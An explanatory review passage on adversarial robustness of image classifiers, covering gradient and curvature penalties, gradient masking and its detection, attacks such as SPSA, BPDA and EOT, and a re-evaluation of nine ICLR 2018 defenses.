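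The gap grew from 0.4 points at a budget of 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. Under 100-step PGD, it stayed below ten points at every budget up to 32/255. One would expect the gap to widen if the penalty controls the slope well and the curvature less well, since the contribution of curvature grows with the square of the distance. The gaps at the smaller budgets may also make the penalty look better than it is, because the adversarially trained network was trained for 4/255.

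Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues looked for signs of gradient masking and found none. Adversarial images transferred from the adversarially trained network left the gradient-penalized network with 63.6% robust accuracy. PGD using the network's own gradients was the stronger attack, leaving 54%. Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered robust accuracy by 0.02 points, and adding further attacks lowered it by 0.08.

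They also trained a Swin Transformer on FGSM examples, which is equivalent to first order to training with an l1 gradient penalty. Its robustness collapsed partway through training. At epoch 57 it resisted FGSM on 52% of images but 100-step PGD on under 10%. The explicit penalty never produced such a collapse, so the higher-order terms that this equivalence ignores can matter a great deal in practice.

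On CIFAR-10 the gap was smaller still, but the comparison is less convincing because the adversarially trained baseline is weak. With a small residual network at 8/255, the penalty gave 77.7% clean and 39.6% robust accuracy, and adversarial training gave 69.8% and 42.1%. Four years earlier, Croce and Hein had measured 83.3% clean and 43.2% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The experiment also provides another check for masking. PGD with five restarts overstated robust accuracy by about seven points relative to AutoAttack for both networks, so the penalty did not make PGD any less reliable than adversarial training did.

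### Why the activation function matters

Earlier attempts on large datasets had failed or been inconclusive, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of the difference to the activation function, the nonlinear function each unit applies to its input. ReLU has a kink at zero, while GeLU and SiLU have a similar shape but are smooth. They took a pretrained ResNet-50, replaced its ReLUs with GeLUs or SiLUs, and briefly retrained each version to recover its accuracy. They then trained copies of every version for 50 epochs with either the gradient penalty or adversarial training. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at 4/255.

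| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Replacing ReLU with GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23 points under the gradient penalty and by one point under adversarial training. The ReLU network's low clean accuracy shows that it failed to learn the task, rather than that small gradients were masking a weakness.

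This happens because training reduces the penalty by double backpropagation, which differentiates a gradient and so uses the second derivative of the activation function. For ReLU, that derivative is zero everywhere except at an input of 0, where it is undefined. The training step therefore doesn't account for the jump in the gradient when a unit switches on or off, and a step that should lower the penalty may raise it. Adversarial training needs only first derivatives. Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference formula also needs only first derivatives, which may be why they could train ReLU networks with a useful penalty. Even with smooth activations, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues needed an optimizer that adapts its step size and a very low initial learning rate, because the gradient norm changes drastically early in training.

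Smoothness can also be excessive, at least in adversarial training. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) used adjustable activation functions such as

σ(x) = (1/α) · ln(1 + e^(αx))

The second derivative of this function peaks at zero, where it equals α/4. As α grows, the bend gets sharper and the function approaches ReLU. Yu and colleagues varied the peak from 1 to 50 in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, using three versions of adversarial training. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was highest when the peak was between 4 and 10. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, their best function, with a peak of 7, reached 54.8%. GeLU, with a peak of 0.8, reached 51.7%, ReLU reached 51.4%, and SiLU (also called Swish) reached 48.1%.

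Yu and colleagues' explanation is that too gentle a bend in the activation function leaves the network nearly linear and short of capacity, while too sharp a bend increases the loss's curvature with respect to the weights, which other researchers have linked to poorer generalization. They measured this curvature, rather than curvature with respect to the input, in networks with ordinary training. They ran each setting once and trained no network with a gradient penalty. Their result suggests that GeLU may not be the best choice for penalized networks either, but training with a penalty requires second derivatives for a different reason, so the best range of sharpness could differ.

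### Curvature between the image and the attack

The loss's curvature with respect to the input helps explain the 4.5-point gap between the penalized Swin Transformer and the adversarially trained one. At clean images, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured an average l2 gradient norm of 0.31 in both networks. The average largest curvature was 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training, compared with around a million in the ordinarily trained network. The penalty flattened the loss far more than its formula requires, which supports the view of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues that training does not usually satisfy the penalty by creating only tiny flat spots in the loss.

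As the researchers moved from a clean image toward its adversarial version, the gradient and curvature rose faster in the penalized network than in the adversarially trained one. The penalized network's loss was also less linear between random points within the perturbation budget, with more than twice the error. The researchers suggest that this network overfits to the clean images. When they applied the penalty at adversarial images instead, robust accuracy reached 56.5%, matching adversarial training. But that run started from the adversarially trained network and needed PGD at every step, so it lost the penalty's advantage of requiring less computation.

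Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, derived how curvature limits robustness. Suppose the loss near an image is quadratic and has to rise by c before the label changes. Let g be the gradient, ν the largest curvature and u the direction in which that curvature occurs. The l2 distance r to the nearest adversarial example then satisfies

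( √(‖g‖² + 2νc) − ‖g‖ ) / ν ≤ r ≤ ( √((g·u)² + 2νc) − |g·u| ) / ν

The left side has the same form as the certified radius of Weng and colleagues. The right side shows that high curvature guarantees a nearby adversarial example. If c = 1, the gradient has length 1, g·u = 0.5 and there is almost no curvature, the nearest adversarial example is at a distance between 1 and 2, and halving the gradient doubles both bounds. If the curvature is 10 instead, the distance is between 0.36 and 0.40, and halving the gradient raises the bounds only to 0.40 and 0.42. A gradient penalty therefore adds little robustness unless the curvature falls too.

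This result, and the observation that adversarial training sharply lowers curvature, led Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues to penalize curvature directly. Their method, CURE, adds a term that measures how much the gradient changes over a short step:

‖∇L(x + h·z) − ∇L(x)‖²

The direction z follows the signs of the gradient because the loss tends to curve most in roughly that direction. After ordinary training, they trained the networks for 20 more epochs with the penalty. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet reached 41.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. A ResNet-18 reached 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training.

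### Claimed and re-tested figures

The robust accuracies given above for penalized networks all come from the researchers who trained them. Croce and Hein independently tested some related methods when they ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for every model but one, and in 13 cases it was lower by more than ten percentage points. Three of the tested methods use regularization, one on the gradient's appearance, one on the curvature of the loss and one on its linearity. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with ordinary adversarial training for comparison.

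| Method | Network | Clean accuracy in re-test | Claimed robust accuracy | Re-tested robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JARN | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 93.8% | 15.5% | 0.3% |
| CURE | ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 36.3% | 33.7% |
| CURE | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 83.1% | 41.4% | 38.5% |
| Local linearity regularization | Wide ResNet-40-8 | 86.3% | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |

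The robustness of JARN, the method of Chan and colleagues, collapsed. JARN builds on the observation that the input gradients of robust networks look like faint copies of the image, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Chan and colleagues hoped that training a classifier to have image-like gradients would also make it robust. They trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell real images from the classifier's input gradients, and trained the classifier to fool it.

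In Chan and colleagues' own tests, JARN's robust accuracy was 67.2% under FGSM, 50.0% under five-step PGD, 27.6% under ten steps and 15.5% under twenty, with no sign of leveling off. Croce and Hein retrained JARN from the released code, so their network was not identical, but 100 steps of an improved PGD on the usual loss left only 2.1%, whereas AutoAttack's gradient-free attack left 71.4%. JARN's gradients were therefore useful to an attacker, and the original evaluation used too few steps. Chan and colleagues had checked for gradient masking with transferred images and found none, which was probably correct, but a network can have almost no robustness even when its gradients are not masked.

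They also combined JARN with one-step adversarial training and reported 46.7% under twenty-step PGD, slightly above their multi-step adversarial baseline. Croce and Hein's results do not cover that version. The direction of the gradient can still matter, despite JARN's collapse. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer to align its class-score gradients with the edges in each image, without penalizing their size, and it kept 35.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255. But when they aligned only the gradient's absolute values, the network met the target with gradients that flipped sign from pixel to pixel, and it gained no robustness.

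CURE held up when Croce and Hein tested the original networks. Their attacks lowered robust accuracy by 2.6 and 2.9 points, about as much as for adversarial training. The original evaluation had also indicated that the robustness was real. Going from 20 to 100 PGD steps had lowered the Wide ResNet's accuracy by only 0.3 points, and a gradient-free attack had done worse than PGD. The remaining drop came mainly from attacks that aim at particular wrong classes. CURE does make networks more robust, but their robust accuracy is several points lower than with adversarial training.

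Local linearity regularization, proposed in 2019, was the only method whose robust accuracy did not fall. Qin and colleagues, who proposed it, had already tested it with a PGD variant that used 180 restarts and 200 iterations. Its robust accuracy is almost nine points above that of the original adversarial training. But as Chan and colleagues describe it, the method reduces the gap between the true loss and its linear approximation at adversarial examples, so it has to search for those examples during training. Its success therefore supports making the loss nearly linear much more strongly than it supports penalties that use only clean images.

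None of the 49 models used a plain penalty on the size of the gradient. Finlay and Oberman's results therefore rest on their own four attacks, which predate AutoAttack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did run AutoAttack and have released their code and models, so other researchers can attack the same networks.

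## Attack methods: detecting masked gradients and working around them

When PGD fails against a network, the network may be robust or its gradients may be masked. Researchers find out which by comparing attacks that use the network's gradients with attacks that do not. If the gradients are masked, the researchers try to repair or replace them.

### Attacking through a substitute

One early way to do without the target's gradient was to attack through a substitute model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues trained the substitute using only the labels that the target network returned. They started with 100 handwritten digits and repeated three steps:

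1. Send the images to the target and record its labels.
2. Train a substitute network on these labels.
3. Make a new image from each existing one by adding λ · sign(∇ₓF(x)), where F is the substitute's output for the class that the target assigned and λ is a step size.

The new images lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, so their labels help locate the target's decision boundary. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn. The collection doubles in each round and reaches 800 images after three rounds. The attacker then runs FGSM on the substitute and sends the resulting images to the target. The substitute need not be a close copy of the target; after nine rounds, a basic substitute gave the same label as a target network on only 78% of test digits.

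An attack that computes adversarial images on a substitute model does not use the target's gradient, so masking that gradient does not help. FGSM images computed on digit classifiers trained with defensive distillation mostly failed to fool them, but images computed on a substitute succeeded at all three distillation temperatures that Papernot and colleagues tried.

### Training that produces misleading gradients

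Adversarial training can also cause masking, as Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. They pointed out that training against a one-step attack has two solutions. Either the network becomes robust, so that no permitted change raises its loss much, or its loss curves so sharply near each image that the single step goes in a useless direction. Both give a low loss on the examples generated during training.

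They examined an Inception v3 image classifier that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist a one-step attack. The attack resembles FGSM but lowers the loss for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table gives error rates on 10,000 test images at a perturbation budget of 16/256. Without an attack, both networks misclassify 22% of images.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
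|---|---|---|
| One step, using the network's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, using the gradient of another network (Inception v4) | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| A random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Against the ordinary network, attacks computed from its own gradient worked much better than attacks computed from another network's, but against the adversarially trained network they worked worse. Tramèr and colleagues therefore began with a random step, which moves every color value up or down at random by half the budget, and used the other half for a gradient step. The random step takes the attack out of the sharply curved region. On the adversarially trained network, this combination did better than two gradient steps, so a random direction was a better first step than the gradient at the original image.

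The adversarially trained network's gradient was misleading even though it was larger than the ordinary network's, with an average norm of 0.17 compared with 0.10. Tramèr and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the changes made by one-step and multi-step attacks, which is 1 when the changes point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It was 0.13 in the ordinary network and 0.02 in the adversarially trained one. Masking can therefore occur without the lower gradient norm that a gradient penalty produces.

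As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues also trained the network on adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks, since training cannot weaken those examples. With the best mix, the highest error rate under transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%. White-box attacks that used several steps or a random first step still succeeded about as often as before.

### Three types of obfuscated gradients

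Athalye and colleagues divide obfuscated gradients, the masking that follows from a defense's design, into three types:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. The usual cause is an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or a numerical fault. Some operations are differentiable but still have gradients that do not lead to a high loss.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run, because the defense randomly alters either the image or the network.
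- Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defense feeds the output of one computation into the next many times over, which amounts to a very deep network. If each of 100 rounds multiplies the gradient by 0.8, it shrinks to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its original size. If each multiplies it by 1.2, it grows about 83 million times larger.

A single defense can combine several of these, for example by dropping random pixels and then filling the gaps with a procedure that has no derivative.

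### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues also list five results that suggest masked gradients:

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack can improve on its first step, so it should come out ahead. If it does not, it has probably become stuck at a local peak of the loss.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and can use the gradient as well.
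3. Attacks with an unlimited budget do not reach 100% success. Without a limit, the attacker can turn any photograph into plain gray, which leaves the classifier nothing to recognize.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. Random changes usually move the loss far less than a change that follows a good gradient, so they should not succeed where the gradient fails.
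5. A larger budget does not increase success. Every change that a small budget allows is also allowed under a larger one, so success should never fall, and a much larger budget should raise it clearly.

Any of these signs is good evidence that an attack is not working properly. Their absence is much weaker evidence that a defense is robust, because the tests compare attacks with one another, not with the unknown true robust accuracy. Suppose a defense's true robust accuracy is 10%, but its noisy gradients hinder every attack, so that measured accuracy is 50% under PGD, 65% under FGSM and 70% under a black-box attack. If larger budgets still make the attacks more successful and random sampling finds no adversarial examples, the defense passes all five tests even though the reported 50% is 40 points too high.

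Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the signs may not cover every case of masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that other researchers nevertheless came to treat them as a sufficient test. The paper studies defenses that inject random noise into a network, and uses a counterexample to show that passing the test does not rule out masking as the main source of robustness. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes a subtler fault that also inflates robust accuracy but differs from all three types of obfuscated gradients.

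Papers still commonly use these signs as evidence for new defenses. *MPD-SGR* (2025) applies all five to spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in pulses, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) relies on three similar checks. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of a spiking object detector, uses the comparison between transferred and white-box attacks as its main test and leaves the full AutoAttack suite to future work. The checks cannot establish that these networks are as robust as reported, though they may be. In their conference talk, Athalye and colleagues said that an evaluation should be a failed attempt to show that the defense is wrong.

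### Attacks that use no gradients

A network can mask its gradients from one attack and not from another. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, made this precise by defining a model's obscurity to an attack f:

Obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f)

Here L is the average worst-case loss within the budget, and L̂ is the average loss on the examples that f finds. The adversarially trained Inception network is highly obscure to a single gradient step but much less so when a random step comes first. Nobody can compute L for a large network, but the obscurity is at least the difference in average loss between a stronger attack and f.

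For a stronger attack, Uesato and colleagues used SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs alone. Let J(x) be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so that J is negative once the network is wrong. The estimate is the average, over many random draws, of

[ J(x + δv) − J(x − δv) ] / (2δ) · v

where v is a random list of +1s and −1s, one for each color value, and δ is a small step. Each draw changes all the color values at once and measures the effect by running the network twice. Multiplying by v turns this one measurement into a rough estimate of every entry of the gradient. The errors in these estimates have random signs, so they largely cancel over many draws. The attack then takes a step that lowers J, projects the image back into the budget and repeats. Because δ is not infinitesimal, the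 two runs can fall on either side of a jump where the derivative is zero, so SPSA can attack defenses that round their inputs.

SPSA can also support a claim of robustness. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Uesato and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. The strongest network in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) kept 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD. This SPSA attack ran the network at least 300,000 times per image, drawing 8,192 samples in each of 40 steps.

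In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend comparing gradient-based and gradient-free attacks image by image, because averages can hide images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. They also warn that gradient-free attacks can fail too. At the time, these attacks did badly against randomized defenses, where the difference between two runs may reflect new random numbers and not the change to the image. SPSA also needs the network's scores, so a defense that conceals them can stop it. Attacks that need only the predicted label, such as the Boundary Attack, which moves along the decision boundary toward the original image, make many more queries. Black-box attacks in general can need over 100,000 queries per image.

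### Measuring the degree of masking

In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Carlos Gomes tried to measure masking directly instead of looking for telltale results. Of the measures he tested, the two that worked best were the cosine similarity between the changes made by FGSM and ten-step PGD, and the similarity between PGD's total changes after consecutive steps. If gradients are a good guide, FGSM and PGD should move the image in similar directions, and PGD should rarely change direction.

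Gomes included Jacobian regularization, which is similar to the gradient penalty but acts on the derivatives of all the class scores instead of the derivative of the loss. He thought it especially likely to mask gradients because it acts on them directly. The table gives his results on CIFAR-10 for attacks at 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
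| Ordinary (ResNet-18) | 97.5% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 |
| Adversarial, FGSM at 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 |
| Adversarial, PGD at 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% | 0.72 |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 1 | 63.5% | 18.5% | 13.0% | 10.0% | 0.67 |
| CURE | 77.5% | 40.5% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 0.77 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 39.0% | 0.45 |

The FGSM-trained network is so heavily masked against FGSM that it classifies FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. The network with the Jacobian penalty does not show this pattern. Its similarity is close to that of the PGD-trained network, PGD overstates its robust accuracy by only three points, and SPSA is a weaker attack than PGD, leaving 22% accuracy. Its robustness is low, but masked gradients do not conceal this. Weaker penalties gave similar results, with similarities of 0.58 and 0.64 and even less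 robustness. CURE, the curvature penalty, also shows little sign of masking. These results are evidence against treating such penalties as a form of masking, although Gomes tested only small networks on one dataset.

A low similarity score shows only that a single gradient step is a poor guide, since the ordinary network scores as low as the FGSM-trained one. Scores also depend on the architecture, as Gomes notes, so comparison requires a robust network of the same kind. Another weakness is that the measure uses PGD to represent the best direction. On the network trained by adversarial interpolation, PGD overstates robust accuracy by more than 34 points, yet the similarity is a middling 0.45.

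Later papers use simpler checks. *Keep It Real* (2025), which studies defenses that compress images before classifying them, replaces the gradient of a compression model with random noise. The attack worked about as well as before, which suggests that the original gradient contained little useful information. *DRIFT* (2025) compares the computed gradient with the slope measured over short steps in random directions and reports only small differences. This check can detect an incorrect gradient, but not one that is correct at the image and misleading across the perturbation budget, as in the network Tramèr and colleagues examined.

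Masking is only one reason that attacks fail. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, devised six automatic tests that also catch mistakes in the attack itself:

| Failure | How the test detects it | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | BPDA, or an attack on the logits |
| Unstable loss | The loss varies by at least 10% on average at random points very close to the image | EOT |
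| Lost success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later point that is not one | Return the best point found |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement | More steps or a different step size |
| Wrong target | The result fools the substitute but not the real defense | Attack the whole defense |
| Dead end | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | A different loss |

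Pintor and colleagues found the "lost success" fault in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 10 was enough to reduce the robust accuracy of one published ensemble defense from 48% to 0%.

The "dead end" test also flagged six published robust models, and Pintor and colleagues concluded that the evaluations of all six were unreliable. That conclusion may be too strong. When Gomes ran PGD without a perturbation budget on a network from one of the same papers, by Yair Carmon and colleagues, its accuracy fell to zero. An unlimited attack can fail because the attack itself is flawed, even if the robust accuracy measured at 8/255 is about right. Pintor and colleagues also warn that a stronger attack may still succeed when none of the six tests finds a problem.

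### BPDA: replacing a missing derivative

Once an evaluator knows why a gradient is useless, it is often possible to build a better one. For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defense applies a preprocessing step g to the image and then runs an ordinary classifier f. Backpropagation computes the gradient in two stages, first through f and then through g. If g rounds its input, its zero derivative wipes out the useful gradient from f. BPDA changes only the second stage:

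1. Run the image x through the real g to obtain g(x).
2. Run g(x) through the classifier and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate through the classifier to find the gradient of the loss at g(x).
4. Backpropagate through a smooth substitute for g. If g(x) is close to x, the substitute can be the identity function, which passes the gradient back unchanged.
5. Take a PGD step with the result, project the image back into the budget and repeat.

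Suppose a defense rounds every color value to one of eight levels, the multiples of 1/7. A value of 0.49 becomes 3/7, or about 0.43. A tiny change to 0.49 does not affect the result, so the gradient is zero. But if the attacker adds 0.031, which an 8/255 budget allows, the value becomes 0.521 and rounds to 4/7, or about 0.57. The classifier's input then changes by 0.14, more than four times the amount the attacker added. If the classifier's gradient at 0.43 is positive, BPDA keeps raising the original value. With PGD steps of 2/255, the first step leaves the rounded value unchanged, and the second crosses the threshold at 0.5.

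Most color values are too far from a rounding threshold to cross it. If the values are evenly spread, an upward push of 8/255 moves about 22% of them to the next level. Each of those moves by 1/7, so rounding concentrates the attacker's changes in fewer values but leaves the average change over all values at about 0.031.

The attacker uses the smooth substitute only on the backward pass because only that pass needs a derivative. If the attacker also used it on the forward pass, the calculation would describe a system without the defense. In the example, the classifier would receive 0.49 instead of 0.43, and the attack might stop at an image that fools the undefended classifier but not the defended one. By running the real g forward, the attacker computes the defended system's true loss and takes the classifier's gradient at the input the classifier actually receives. Athalye and colleagues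 found that using a substitute on both passes made the attack many times less effective against one defense and completely ineffective against another.

Pintor and colleagues found the same problem in a defense that compressed images as JPEG files before classifying them. The defense had 51% robust accuracy when they computed adversarial examples on the undefended network with a strong version of PGD, but 1% when they used BPDA.

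Even a differentiable defense can look robust if the evaluator attacks only part of it. The winner of a 2017 defense competition used a neural network to clean each image before classifying it. When Uesato and colleagues attacked the classifier alone and tested the resulting images on the full defense, accuracy on ImageNet was 75% at a perturbation budget of 2/255. But the cleaning network was differentiable, so they could run ordinary PGD through both networks together, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

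Because BPDA's gradient is only approximate, the attack often needs more steps than ordinary PGD. It also depends on choosing a reasonable substitute, so a failed attack does not prove that a defense is robust. BPDA can help even when a derivative exists, if a smoother substitute gives a more useful gradient.

### EOT: averaging over randomness

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) began as a way to fool classifiers with physical objects. An adversarial photograph often stops working when the camera angle or lighting changes. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) therefore looked for a pattern that works on average over many such changes. They 3D-printed a turtle with such a pattern on its surface and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. An image classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in two.

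The same method works against defenses that transform the image at random. If t is a random transformation, the attacker tries to raise the average loss over all the transformations that the defense might choose. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from k random draws:

∇ₓ E[ L(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ L(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓ L(tᵢ(x))

The attacker draws new transformations at every step, because an image optimized against a fixed handful may fail on others.

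To see why averaging matters, suppose one entry of the true gradient is 0.1 and the defense's randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. PGD uses only the sign of each entry, and a single sample has the right sign 54% of the time. Averaging k samples divides the noise by √k, so the mean of 100 samples has the right sign 84% of the time and the mean of 1,000 samples 99.9% of the time. In 100 steps, an attack that uses one sample per step moves the corresponding color value the right way about 54 times and the wrong way about 46 times, for a net gain of only about eight steps.

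A defense with a huge number of possible random choices may still be easy to attack. Carlini and colleagues note that an image that fools the classifier under a moderate number of random draws often fools it under new ones too. They suggest first holding the random numbers fixed and checking that the attack succeeds. If it fails, the attack probably has a fault that averaging over draws will not correct. Once it succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and measure how the success rate changes.

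Averaging can also help against a network with no randomness. Pintor and colleagues attacked a classifier whose loss is so jagged that the gradient at any one point is uninformative. They averaged the gradients at 2,000 points scattered around the image, ran more steps and kept the best result. These changes lowered the classifier's robust accuracy from 67% to 9%.

### Reparameterization: avoiding the long computation

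Some defenses clean an image with a long optimization loop, and the gradient vanishes or explodes on the way back through it. Reparameterization avoids the loop by searching only among images that the loop leaves unchanged. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is a differentiable function chosen so that

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

g is again the defense's preprocessing step. The defended classifier's output is then f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)), so the attacker can compute the gradient with respect to z without differentiating through g.

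For example, suppose the inputs are points in a plane and the defense moves each one onto a circle of radius 1 by many small corrections. The attacker can set h(z) = (cos z, sin z), which is always on the circle, and search over the angle z. If the original point is at angle 0 and the classifier's answer changes just before angle 0.1, the attacker can choose z = 0.1. The new point is about 0.1 from the original, and the defense does not move it back.

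With real images, the defense might move each input toward images that an image-generating network can produce. The attacker can then use that network as h and search for an output that lies within the budget of the original photograph and fools the classifier. This works only if the loop leaves such images unchanged. If the loop moves them slightly, the classifier may receive a different image from the one the attacker optimized. BPDA is then an alternative, since it runs the real loop in the forward pass and needs only an approximate derivative in the backward pass.

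## Case study: nine defenses published at ICLR 2018

In their talk, Athalye and colleagues counted 13 defense papers accepted by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2018. They attacked the nine whose designers claimed security against white-box attackers but offered no proof. The papers they left out included two with proofs and one whose designers claimed security only against black-box attacks. They attacked every paper that met this rule, so they could not select only easy targets.

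Athalye and colleagues attacked each defense using the dataset, distance measure and limit on the size of changes that its designers had chosen. Larger changes would have made the attacks easier but would not have tested the original claims. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used the whole test set and counted any wrong label as a success. On ImageNet, they used 1,000 random images and tried to make the classifier predict a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder but avoids counting minor errors, such as confusing two breeds of dog, as successes. The attacks ran for 100 to 10,000 steps. Complete code was public for only four of the nine defenses, and they released their own re-implementations of all nine.

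| Defense | Dataset | Budget | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l-infinity) | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l-infinity) | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.05 (l2, root mean square) | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l-infinity) | no claim as a defense | 5% |
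| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l-infinity) | one-step tests only | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (l-infinity) | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l-infinity) | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (l2, per pixel) | 96% | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l-infinity) | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (l-infinity) | 16% | 15% |

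Thermometer encoding has two rows because its designers tested it with and without adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues count it among the six defenses they broke completely, but they completely broke only the version without adversarial training. Their paper also gives inconsistent budgets for the input transformations, 0.05 in the text and 0.005 in the summary table.

### Thermometer encoding

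In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) tried to make networks less linear, since Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed linearity for adversarial examples. They replaced each color value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, entry k is 1 if the value is above k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Like rounding, the encoding leaves an attacker without a gradient, so Buckman and colleagues designed an attack that searches over the encodings themselves and used it for both adversarial training and testing. They reported raising the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.00% to 79.16%.

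One of the paper's own results should have raised concern. Adversarial images made on an ordinary adversarially trained network and transferred to the network with the encoding reduced its accuracy to 67%, which was 13 points lower than under an attack with full access to the defended network. A transfer attack outperforming a full-access attack is one of the warning signs of masked gradients.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, with the real encoding on the forward pass and a ramp in its place on the backward pass:

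τ̂(x)ₖ = min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

Here l is the number of levels. Rounding each entry of the ramp up to a whole number gives the encoding exactly. For x = 0.66 and k = 3, the ramp has the value 0.36, which rounds up to 1. The paper has "floor" (rounding down) where it needs "ceiling"; rounding down would turn every entry into 0. The ramp has a slope of 1 wherever the encoding has a 1 and 0 elsewhere, so the attacker's gradient for a color value is the sum of the network's gradients over the entries that are 1.

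Without adversarial training, the encoding kept 50% accuracy against the original attack, but BPDA reduced this to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. For the adversarially trained version, Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% accuracy with the original attack, then reduced it to 30% with their own. Adversarial training without the encoding keeps 47%, so the network was 17 points worse than the standard method, although it had seemed 30 points better.

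The likely reason is that the network was trained on examples from the weak attack and none from the stronger one, so it learned to resist only the weak attack. Training on BPDA examples might recover some of the loss, so the comparison does not show that the encoding itself is harmful, but it also gives no reason to use the encoding.

### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, resized each ImageNet photograph from 299 pixels per side to a random size between 299 and 330, then placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel square of zeros. This gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The method needs no retraining. Inception-v3 classified all the test images correctly without the defense and 97.3% of them with it.

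Xie and colleagues wrote that the strongest attacker would take all the patterns into account, but they considered this "computationally impossible" and doubted that such an attack would converge. In their hardest test, they instead optimized each image against 21 fixed patterns and then ran the defense with new random ones. On Inception-v3, one-step FGSM with a budget of 10/255 left 32.8% accuracy. Two iterative attacks were less effective. DeepFool, which repeatedly steps toward an estimate of the nearest decision boundary, left 81.3%, and an optimization attack by Carlini and Wagner left 62.9%.

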